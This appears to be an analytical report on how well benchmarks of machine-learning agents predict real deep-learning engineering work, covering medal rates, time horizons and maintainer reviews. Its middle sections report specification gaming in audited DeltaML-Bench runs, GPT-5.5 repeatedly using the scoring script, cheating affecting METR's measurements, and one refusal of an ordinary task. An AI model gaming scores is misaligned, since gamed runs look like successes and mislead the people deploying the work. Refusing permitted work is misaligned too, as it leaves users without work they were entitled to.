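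Medals are a crude measure of how good a model is. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs in which 150 teams had perfect scores. A submission scoring 0.99996 out of 1 wins no medal there, although it beats about 88% of the entries. One of the study's 17 competitions, which had a small leaderboard, produced more than half of the gold medals.

A high medal rate also doesn't carry over to every kind of deep-learning work. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia et al. (2026) gave agents 20 medical-imaging challenges, and most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile of human experts. One of those agents, R&D-Agent, has a 35% medal rate on the MLE-bench leaderboard when it runs on GPT-5. Kenia et al. attribute the failures to gaps in medical knowledge and in engineering. Current models would probably do better on these challenges.

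### Training from scratch, and improving published research

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can train networks from scratch. The seven tasks include classifying images, forecasting electricity-transformer temperatures and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. The agent gets a simple working training script and has 40 to 120 minutes on one chip to beat it. It can't use the internet, and only one task allows pretrained networks. When time runs out, the test software loads the best saved model and scores it. An agent's overall result is its average improvement over the simple script, with no pass mark.

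*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) collects 48 tasks, each consisting of a published paper, its code, its dataset and the result the paper reports. The agent succeeds if it beats that result by any amount.

Three other tests cover different parts of the work. According to *FML-bench* (2026), ML-Dev-Bench has 30 handcrafted tasks from the machine-learning workflow, so passing them is evidence more about separate steps, such as handling a dataset or debugging, than about a whole project. *TML-Bench* (2026) uses Kaggle-style problems with tables of data, scores predictions on data the agent never sees, and reports the median of five runs to reduce the effect of a lucky one. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce the findings of machine-learning papers. A language model grades their work against a detailed list of requirements, so an agent can earn credit for correct code even if its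 results don't match. OpenAI uses a ten-paper version to check whether new models could help improve AI.

### One task from start to score

In one *DeltaML-Bench* task, the agent has to predict whether drug molecules are toxic. The published network has an AUC of 0.97, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic molecule above a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. The score is the percentage improvement:

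score = 100 · (AUC − 0.97) / 0.97

Negative scores count as zero, and a perfect AUC of 1 would score 3.1.

Moukpe and colleagues describe a run by Claude Sonnet 4. The agent listed the files, found the authors' notebook and read it before writing anything. It then wrote a training loop and trained a network with 3.6 million weights for 30 passes through the data. After five passes, the AUC on data held back from training was 0.9947. The training loss kept falling, but after 20 passes the AUC had dropped to 0.9411 because the network had begun to memorise the training molecules.

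The result therefore depended on which version the agent submitted. If the test data gave the same values, the network from the fifth pass would score 2.5 and the one from the thirtieth pass, with an AUC of 0.9417, would score zero. After the agent submitted, an audit confirmed that the program had loaded the real data, updated the network on more than 600 batches and calculated the AUC from its predictions on the test set. The run counted as a valid success and took nine minutes of the six hours allowed.

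This was competent work, including the check on held-back data that the factory's engineers would also need. But the success criterion is weak, because even a gain of a fraction of a percent, which could easily be luck, counts as beating the paper. The target is the figure printed in the paper, and the benchmark's builders checked only that training would start, not that the code reproduced that figure. An agent may therefore beat it because the measurement has changed. On a news-summarisation task, Claude's average gain in one set-up was 110%, which would raise the usual measure of overlap with a reference summary from 27.4 to about 57.5. A difference in measurement is a more likely explanation for such a large gain than far better summaries.

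### The same agent, run again

Repeated runs measure reliability directly. The *DeltaML-Bench* results for each task are detailed enough to calculate pass@k and all-k success for GPT-5 in the better of its two scaffolds:

| GPT-5 on *DeltaML-Bench* | Four runs, six-hour limit | Two runs, 12-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt succeeds | 34% | 49% |
| At least one of two attempts succeeds | 47% | 56% |
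| Both of two attempts succeed | 20% | 42% |
| At least one of four attempts succeeds | 62% | not measured |
| All four attempts succeed | 15% | not measured |

With a six-hour limit, GPT-5 beat the published result in at least one run on 30 of the 48 tasks, but in every run on only seven. A team that got a good result from one run could easily fail to beat the published result on the next.

On 23 of the tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 36% to 52% under the longer time limit, even though its runs averaged less than 1.2 hours under both limits and used hardly any of the extra time. This casts doubt on whether the table shows that longer runs are more reliable. Chance could explain much of the rise, since the rates come from 92 runs under one limit and 46 under the other.

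Agents can be far more consistent on Kaggle competitions. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a medal rate of 70.2% over three 24-hour runs, or about 158 medals in 225 attempts. Its agent won at least one medal in 54 of the 75 competitions, a pass@3 of 72%. Medals in all three runs of those 54 would have totaled 162, so the agent missed only about four times in competitions where it won at least once. It must therefore have won a medal in all three runs in at least about 67% of competitions. A day-long search through many candidate models probably reduces much of the variation due to luck. Because results differ so little between runs, running the agent again would rarely turn a failure into a medal.

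Kampa and colleagues ran each agent five times on each of their seven tasks. A run is valid if it leaves a model that the test software can load and score.

| Model | Valid runs out of 35 | Average improvement | Improvement using best of five runs | Image classification accuracy, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34 | 30.2% | 32.5% | 69.0% ± 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 29.3% | 32.0% | 68.1% ± 2.5 |
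| GPT-5.5 | 35 | 28.7% | 32.5% | 66.4% ± 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 66.2% ± 5.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 23.3% | 29.2% | 59.3% ± 6.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35 | 19.0% | 25.7% | 60.2% ± 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 33 | 18.8% | 27.3% | 56.1% ± 9.9 |

Opus 4.7 leads Qwen by 11 points on average, but by only 5 when counting only each model's best run. Much of the gap comes from how often each model does well, which a report of best results would not show.

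Nearly all the runs, 239 of 245, produced a valid model, so these agents can reliably get a small training job to work. In three of the six failures, the network worked but the test software couldn't load it, because a PyTorch feature the agent used to speed up training had changed the names of the weights in the saved file. Other agents used the same feature without this problem. Two more failures came from bugs in Qwen's code, and in the sixth Opus 4.7 refused to do the task. The averages in the table leave out these six runs, so they describe how good a model is when the agent delivers one, and a team with a deadline would also need to consider how often agents fail.

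Running more experiments didn't lead to better scores. Qwen started the most training scripts, as many as 36 in one run, and had the lowest average score. All 36 used the same basic type of network with different settings. Opus 4.7 started the fewest scripts but tried several types of network, and stopped exploring when the gains became small.

### The scaffold can change which model wins

Moukpe and colleagues ran two models in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is adapted from METR's RE-Bench, a set of research tasks for comparing agents with human experts. The search-based scaffold tries several solutions, keeps the most promising, backtracks when one fails, and prompts the model to analyse its failures. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

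| Model and time limit | Standard scaffold | Search-based scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, six hours | 9.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, six hours | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 22.9% | 19.8% |

With six hours per run in the standard scaffold, Claude succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5. In the search-based scaffold, GPT-5 was ahead, and with 12 hours it succeeded more than twice as often as Claude. No single ranking of the two models from a coding benchmark could have been right in both scaffolds. GPT-5 spent less time per run in the search-based scaffold, so its gain didn't come from longer computation. The researchers didn't test the parts of the scaffold separately, so the experiment can't identify which part helped.

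The first MLE-bench results had a similar spread. GPT-4o won medals in 1.6%, 4.9% or 8.6% of competitions, depending on the scaffold. Later entries with Gemini 2.5 Pro range from 38.7% to 59.6%.

Scaffolds built for machine learning may matter less as models improve. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested an older and a newer DeepSeek model on 16 of the Kaggle competitions, using three of these scaffolds and DeepSeek's own.

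| Scaffold | Time limit | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 6 hours | 16.7% | 77.1% |
| ScienceFlow | 24 hours | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| MLEvolve | 12 hours | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 hours | 6.3% | 37.5% |

Two of the special scaffolds helped the older model, but all three made the newer one worse, even though it had two to four times as long to work. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to work with the developers' own scaffolds, so outside instructions interfere. The comparison covers only sixteen competitions, but the differences for the newer model are large. An engineering team should therefore test the model with the scaffold it plans to use, and repeat the test after an upgrade.

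### When the score goes up but the work isn't done

Specification gaming means raising the score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Moukpe and colleagues audited every run for this with fixed rules, checks of the training records and a language model that read the logs. In the standard scaffold with six-hour runs, the audit flagged 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 10.9% of GPT-5's. With 12-hour runs, the figures were 47.9% and 9.4%. It flagged no runs in the search-based scaffold. This last result is encouraging, but it covers only two models, and the researchers didn't measure how often their audit misses gaming or flags legitimate work.

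When an agent games the scoring, its score no longer reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. A gamed run can look like a success, so a team that trusted the score might deploy a useless model, whereas an honest failure gets a low score, from which the team can at least see that something is wrong. Average scores then mix skill at training networks with willingness to cheat, so two agents with the same average could differ greatly in skill.

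The published success rates may include some gamed runs. Of the 48 tasks, the closest to the factory's project is detecting faulty industrial products in photographs. All four of Claude's six-hour runs on this task in the standard scaffold count as successes, but the audit flagged all four. No other run by either model succeeded on it. Across all tasks, Claude succeeded in 47 of 192 runs in this set-up, and the figures for each task imply that the audit flagged between 4 and 21 of those successes. If the flagged runs counted as failures, Claude's success rate would fall from 24.5% to between 13.5% and 22.4%, still above GPT-5's 9.4%.

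In the same run logs, repeated technical failures, such as running out of memory, occurred in 89% of the flagged runs, and the gaming tended to start after the agent had used more than 60% of its budget. Moukpe and colleagues caution that neither pattern proves a cause. Still, when an excellent result follows repeated failures, it may be especially important to check how the agent got it.

### Do good coding scores predict good scores here?

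The simplest test would rank at least five models on a general coding benchmark and on one of these benchmarks, then compare the two rankings. Every model would need the same scaffold, budget and date, which public leaderboards don't provide. The budget alone can have a large effect. On MLE-bench, an agent called PiEvolve, which runs mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, won medals in 52.0% of competitions with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24. Dates matter because scaffolds keep improving, so a model entered in December has an advantage over one entered the previous June.

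*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison, though it compares scaffolds rather than benchmarks. It tests eight models on MLE-bench Lite, both in a scaffold built for machine learning and in a general coding tool, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Medals, machine-learning scaffold | Medals, general coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% |
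| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% |
| Ornith-1.5-35B | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 37.9% | 42.4% |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.83, but only 0.57 among the five larger models. One competition is worth 4.5 points, so the order of the top four could easily change in another run. Rankings near the top are unstable even with the same models and competitions, so a general coding benchmark can hardly be expected to predict them.

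Du and colleagues also found that training on the right kind of task can matter more than a model's size. They trained Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest model in the table, on past Kaggle competitions and similar problems, excluding those in MLE-bench. Its medal rate rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, level with the far larger Kimi K3. The trained model also did better on a set of scientific problems, so it had learned more than the Kaggle format. Still, the result favours the view that developers train many separate skills. A model with ordinary coding scores can therefore be very good at this work if its developer trained it for that.

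Saturation on SWE-bench Verified would undermine a comparison of its rankings with those on MLE-bench, even if everything else were equal. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that only 3.6 points separate the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, and that no two of them differ significantly. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's solutions that had originally passed. The top ten on MLE-bench still fall into four distinguishable groups. A low rank correlation between the two top tens might therefore only mean that the SWE-bench order is mostly noise.

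Pass-or-fail scoring also hides differences that matter to a deep-learning engineer. Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the measurements that the tests normally discard. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the same number of tasks. But on a task that involves recovering a PyTorch model, their median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, all of which counted as passes.

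The evidence therefore supports using coding benchmarks to tell strong models from weak ones, since the models that do best here are also recent, capable general models. It doesn't support using them to choose between the current top models or to predict a success rate, which can range from 9% to 49% for a single model on the same 48 tasks.

### Clear goals, small jobs and a visible target

Every agent in these tests is given the exact number to improve. At the factory, "make it better" could mean missing fewer faulty joints or raising fewer false alarms, and somebody has to find out which before training starts. Benchmark builders also remove projects that are hard to get running, but an engineer who inherits one has to work with it. Moukpe and colleagues began with about 380 candidates and dropped any whose code their workers couldn't get running in 15 to 20 minutes.

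The jobs are small as well. Most use a single chip for between 40 minutes and a day, and *DeltaML-Bench* excludes any project that would take more than 24 hours to train. An agent can therefore try another idea when one fails, which would be far too expensive in a training run that lasts for weeks. Some faults can't occur at this scale. The BLOOM bug, for example, could occur only with copies of the same layer on several chips.

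A target score makes debugging much easier. The agent on the toxicity task had a target of 0.97 that was known to be achievable, but the factory's engineer has no such target. A visible score can also mislead. *1GC-7RC* scores four of its seven tasks on validation data, and GPT-5.5 sometimes ran the official scoring script on several networks before combining them, so its results on those tasks may be somewhat too high, like the factory's accuracy after repeated use of the test photographs.

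The test labels usually come from the same source as the training data, too. If someone at the factory had labelled one type of faulty joint as good in both sets, a network that learned the mistake would be marked correct for repeating it. The benchmarks also end once the model is scored, so no agent has to notice that the cameras on the production line store the colour channels in a different order from the training images.

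## Agents and human experts on the same research tasks

An agent's medal rate on Kaggle competitions doesn't show how the agent compares with the engineer it might replace, because the human teams usually had weeks or months and their own choice of hardware, while the agents had a day or less. METR has compared people and agents more directly by giving them the same task, machine and time limit.

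### RE-Bench and its 2024 results

For *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR had 61 machine-learning experts make 71 attempts at seven research-engineering problems, with eight hours per attempt. Two of the problems are to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model and to write fast low-level code for a graphics chip. Another is to repair a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent each token). In the scaling-law problem, participants run small experiments to predict the best design for a larger network. The other three are to build a language model without some of the usual operations, fine-tune the old model GPT-2 to answer questions, and write a scaffold that helps a model solve programming-contest problems in Rust.

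Every participant, human or AI, gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a way to score their progress. The problems have different units, such as seconds or loss, so the researchers convert each result to a common scale:

score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

Here "start" is the starting solution's result, and "reference" is the result of a strong solution that the benchmark's builders prepared. If the starting solution has a loss of 4.0 and the reference solution 2.0, a participant who reaches 2.5 scores 0.75. The experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%, so the problems were hard but feasible in a working day.

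Which side won depended on the time allowed.

| Total time per problem | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

These totals can include several attempts, with only the best one counted. For the experts, 32 hours meant four people working eight hours each. Agents could split their time into many short runs, and they needed to, because most of their solutions scored close to zero. If one half-hour run in 20 goes well, 16 runs have a 56% chance of including at least one good result. The scoring program then shows which result to keep, so the agents' scores measure their capability much better than their reliability.

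The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and on the graphics-chip problem both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it. Wijk and colleagues warn that the benchmark may overstate agents' abilities, because its problems are smaller than those in real research engineering, with clearer objectives and faster feedback. It may also understate them, because running a model costs little compared with an expert's time, so a laboratory could pay for many more attempts.

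Both models are now two years old, so the table does not show how current models compare with experts. The experts outperformed these models in the longer attempts, which is a good reason to test current models on longer tasks, as METR has since done.

### The November 2026 update

METR's older tasks had become too short to measure the newest models. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more tasks and left the long-run doubling time for horizons at 196 days. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, close to the limit of the enlarged suite. When METR added the next leading model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

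Cotra, who works at METR, looked separately at the 19 longest tasks, each of which would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time but only four (21%) reliably, a gap that a single figure of 12 hours doesn't show.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. On the coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. In 2024, agents beat the experts on RE-Bench only when time was short.

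*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a claim from the news site The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The 27-hour figure is closer to three and a half working days, and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

The new figure is also lower than the old suite would suggest. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 60 hours by the autumn. Either the February measurement was too high, which is possible given its wide confidence interval, or the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length. This makes forecasts difficult to judge. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts much too conservative. Eight months later, the best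 public model had a horizon of 27 hours, close to her January prediction but measured on different tasks.

Cheating adds further uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR also included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

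The models are improving at this kind of work. A year earlier, METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". Evidently, a design can approach or pass that bar and still not be one METR would use. There are few of these tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that trends on them will remain hard to establish.

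The test is also demanding because METR's staff know which evaluations they need and which ideas have already failed. They might reject a capable outsider's designs too. The result is therefore evidence that models can't yet take over this work, but weaker evidence that most researchers would do it better.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar shortfall at Epoch AI. Hong tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the ECI.

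Evaluation design overlaps with deep-learning engineering, because a team building a product has to decide how to evaluate it. Before a factory trains a network to detect faults in photographs, for example, someone has to decide which photographs to hold back for testing, whether a missed fault is worse than a false alarm, and how large an improvement has to be before it counts. In METR's coding and optimization tasks, the task writers had already made these decisions.

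### Fast and slow feedback

Agents gain a lot from fast feedback because they write code quickly. Suppose an engineer takes 50 minutes to write each change to a program and an agent takes five, roughly the difference in speed on RE-Bench. If testing a change takes ten minutes, the agent can try 32 changes in eight hours and the engineer can try eight. If testing requires a ten-hour training run, each change takes the agent 10 hours and 5 minutes and the engineer 10 hours and 50 minutes, so the agent is only about 7% faster.

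When tests are slow, the outcome depends mainly on the judgment to choose the right experiment. Extra chips would let the agent test several changes at once, but ten simultaneous runs cost ten times as much as one.

Feedback can also be fast but unclear. If a change raises the accuracy of the factory's model from 91.0% to 91.4%, the gain may be luck, and an agent that keeps every apparent improvement will collect changes that do nothing. Speeding up GPU code gives clearer feedback, because a timer shows the gain within seconds and comparing the outputs shows whether the code still works.

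Models have matched or beaten skilled people on tasks with fast, clear feedback, and have done worst where the only feedback is a person's opinion of the finished work. Most deep-learning engineering falls in between, because training produces a measurable result, but that result is slow to arrive and noisy. RE-Bench provides little evidence about the slowest part of this work, because an eight-hour attempt can't include a longer training run.

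### How uncertain are the hours?

Calculating a horizon of 27 hours requires knowing how long the tasks would take people. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and the cost of measuring them explains why. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

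In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the models' horizons by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. With the same error in the new suite, 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

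An error like this wouldn't change the doubling time. If every true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, measured growth from 1 hour to 8 hours means true growth from 2.3 to 18.4 hours, which is still three doublings. The doubling time would change only if the error depended on the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. If those people worked twice as fast as the people who timed the short tasks, a listed time of 8 hours would correspond to 16 hours for an ordinary engineer. The models would then have made four doublings in the same period instead of three, so the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

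Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In their reanalysis, each task has its own difficulty, and a flexible curve relates difficulty to human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·θ

θ = f(log₂ T) + family effect + task effect

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and T is the time a human takes to complete it. The curve f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others but can't fall. The family effect allows for a group of similar tasks being unusually easy or hard, and the task effect allows for the same in a single task. METR's usual method amounts to making f a straight line and leaving out the two effects.

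Nguyen and Fithian fitted this model to results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks in 79 families, and tested its predictions on families they had left out of the fitting. The model did better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from older AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

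This objection casts more doubt on the time horizons' lengths in minutes or hours than on their trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities, α, on a suitable scale, their chart looked almost identical to METR's chart of time horizons. METR's chart therefore appears to track ability well, even where its times are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that the growth has been exponential.

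The objection could matter more as horizons grow. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the curve will stay close to a straight line for tasks longer than the 30-hour maximum METR had tested. If 30-hour and 100-hour tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a slightly better model could jump from a 30-hour horizon to a 100-hour one. This would look like a breakthrough on the chart, but the factory's engineers might hardly notice the difference.

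On most of METR's two-hour tasks, GPT-5's attempts either all succeeded or all failed, and the reanalysis found the same pattern across models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and METR's curve gave the right odds.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real engineering, and none of this shows whether they do. They also cite two cases in which the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to AI success: METR's own tests on understanding video, and a later study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A horizon measured mostly on software tasks may therefore be far off for work such as choosing training data.

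### The trend on WeirdML

WeirdML is a useful comparison because all 17 of its tasks are in machine learning. In each task, a model gets an unfamiliar dataset and writes a single Python script that trains a network and makes predictions. In one task, the network has to identify a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star from a set of 512 points, some of which outline the shape while the rest are noise. Each script has two minutes to run on one graphics chip. The model then sees its score and the program's output. It can submit up to five scripts, and the best one counts.

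WeirdML's developer had no money to time people on these tasks, so he asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI help. Based on these estimates, the 50% horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8 months).

The 38-hour figure is rough. The four models' estimates for the same task sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at the models' estimates, the developer made his own for three tasks, and his were three to eight times shorter. Adjusting for this would bring Opus 4.6 down to between 5 and 13 hours, close to METR's 12, though he suspects the agreement is a coincidence. The doubling time changed much less, to 5.7 months.

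Progress on small machine-learning problems has therefore been about as fast as on METR's broader set of software tasks, or slightly slower. This is fairly good evidence that the trend isn't limited to ordinary programming. But the WeirdML data end in February 2026, so they can't confirm METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. WeirdML's developer saw no change in the pace of progress, which agrees with Epoch AI's analysis, but both had few early models to compare with.

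WeirdML also shows that tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. The developer calculated separate horizons for reaching low scores, such as 25% or 50%, and high scores, such as 90% or 95%. GPT-5's horizon was shorter for the high scores, even though the calculation allows for the extra time a person would need. Errors in the estimated times could cause some of this difference. He suggests it arises because some tasks require a lot of routine code, which AI writes quickly, while others require one good idea and little code. Writing a new data loader and working out why accuracy has stopped at 91% might each take an engineer two days, but an agent would probably do much better on the data loader.

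### A long horizon and a training codebase

Suppose the factory's engineers are considering a model with a 27-hour horizon. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, because measuring that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The time-horizon formula gives a rough idea if success falls with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (β = 1):

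| Time a skilled newcomer would need | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 95% |
| 7 hours | 79% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 33% |

The top rows are the least certain, since success on short tasks may depend more on broken tests or unclear instructions than on task length. Even if the table is right, a team that needs 95% reliability should give a model jobs that take an hour or two, not three days.

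The times also refer to newcomers to the codebase, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on a few issues. If the factory's codebase is similar, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take the engineer who wrote the code about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. A job that this engineer expects to take three days is therefore probably well beyond the model's 50% horizon.

The horizon is most useful for work that resembles METR's tasks. For example, the factory's engineers might ask an agent to make the data loader twice as fast without changing its batches. The goal is clear, a test takes seconds, and a program can compare every batch with the original. The engineers can reasonably expect a current leading model to do a job like this as well as a skilled contractor. They could also let it try several times and keep the fastest version that passes.

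Finding out why the network misses faulty joints is different, even if it would take a person just as long, because feedback is slow and there is no known target. A longer horizon is still a reason to prefer one model over another for this work, since models have improved at both coding and judgment, but the engineers can't use it to predict how often the model will find the cause. They would learn more by giving the model a few old problems from their project whose causes they already know, without telling it what went wrong.

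## What reviewers and productivity trials find in code that passes tests

Nearly all the studies in which people review model-written code, or time developers who use it, cover general software such as programming libraries and company applications, so they apply only indirectly to deep-learning work. They still matter to the factory's engineers because a reviewer can find faults that an automatic score misses. For example, someone reading the training code for the inspection reports could notice the missing loss mask, though reading code would not reveal mislabelled photographs.

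A team choosing a model needs to know whether models with higher benchmark scores produce more usable work, and how much test pass rates overstate it.

### Reviewing patches that passed

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with full review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and its code passed in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's proposed changes, only four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge into the projects' official code.

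| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Apart from problems with the core function, patches that passed the tests had about as many problems as patches that failed. But the sample included only four passing patches, and even if half of all such patches were ready to merge, all four would fail review about 6% of the time. The researchers estimated that the four needed an average of 26 minutes of repair each, so the agent had done a good part of the work.

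Both projects have strict documentation and formatting rules that the factory's training scripts wouldn't need to meet, but missing tests would let silent faults through.

In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. Judging by the counts for each model, 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68% of those. They were not told which patches came from models.

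The published averages imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the test-passing model patches. METR divides by the human figure to allow for the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency:

adjusted acceptance = 0.38 / 0.68 ≈ 0.56

METR concludes that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not be merged, even after this adjustment. The exact figure is uncertain because the human baseline is based on 47 patches and has a sampling error of about seven points. A baseline of 61% would give an adjusted acceptance rate of 62%, and a baseline of 75% would give 51%.

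Maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code or not fixing the issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches with faulty core functions among those that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

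The models had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which made the review harder than a real one, so METR doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what the models can do. But METR also made the review easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is the most relevant of the three projects for a deep-learning team. After the adjustment, its gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions was 18 percentage points, compared with 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so there is no sign here that reviewers reject machine-learning code more often. But the human fixes in the study average about 17 lines and were made in mature projects with extensive tests, whereas a reviewer of a new training system has far more to check and fewer tests to rely on.

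### Work other than fixing issues

Engineers also restructure code, write tests and work out how an unfamiliar system behaves. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, tests these skills with 284 tasks. A language model grades each answer against an expert's checklist, and the tasks that involve code also have automatic checks.

The difference between grading by tests and grading by checklist is largest for refactoring, restructuring code without changing what it does. If only tests counted, every model would have scored between 60% and 80%. The share of answers that met the essential checklist items was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Models often moved code to a new shared module but left the old copy in place, or failed to update some of the files that used it.

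Tests rarely catch a leftover copy of code because both versions work, but it could cause a silent fault at the factory months later. Suppose an agent moves the code that resizes photographs into a shared module, but the production line keeps using the old copy. When an engineer later improves the shared version, the network will train on photographs resized one way and inspect joints in photographs resized another way.

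In the test-writing tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues replace the working function with an empty one and check whether the agent's tests fail. On one task, GPT-5.4 tested an email-processing function in a situation where the correct result was zero and nothing else changed, so its tests still passed when the researchers replaced the whole function with `return 0`. They repeatedly found this pattern in the failures of top models, whose tests covered the code but checked its behavior only weakly. In training code, a test that the loss is finite has the same weakness. An agent that writes both the training code and its tests may therefore produce a fault and a test that can't detect it.

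Agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own scaffold had the best overall result, 43%, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 29% of the tasks. Scores have since risen. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had 63% on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard for questions about code, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4. Claude Fable 5 led the refactoring tasks in June with 55%.

### How far passing tests overstates usable work

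In METR's maintainer study, maintainers would accept about 38% of test-passing patches as they stood, or about 56% after the adjustment. Test results therefore overstated the amount of usable work by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6. The factor is smaller for a manager willing to send patches back for another round, because many rejected patches needed only minor changes.

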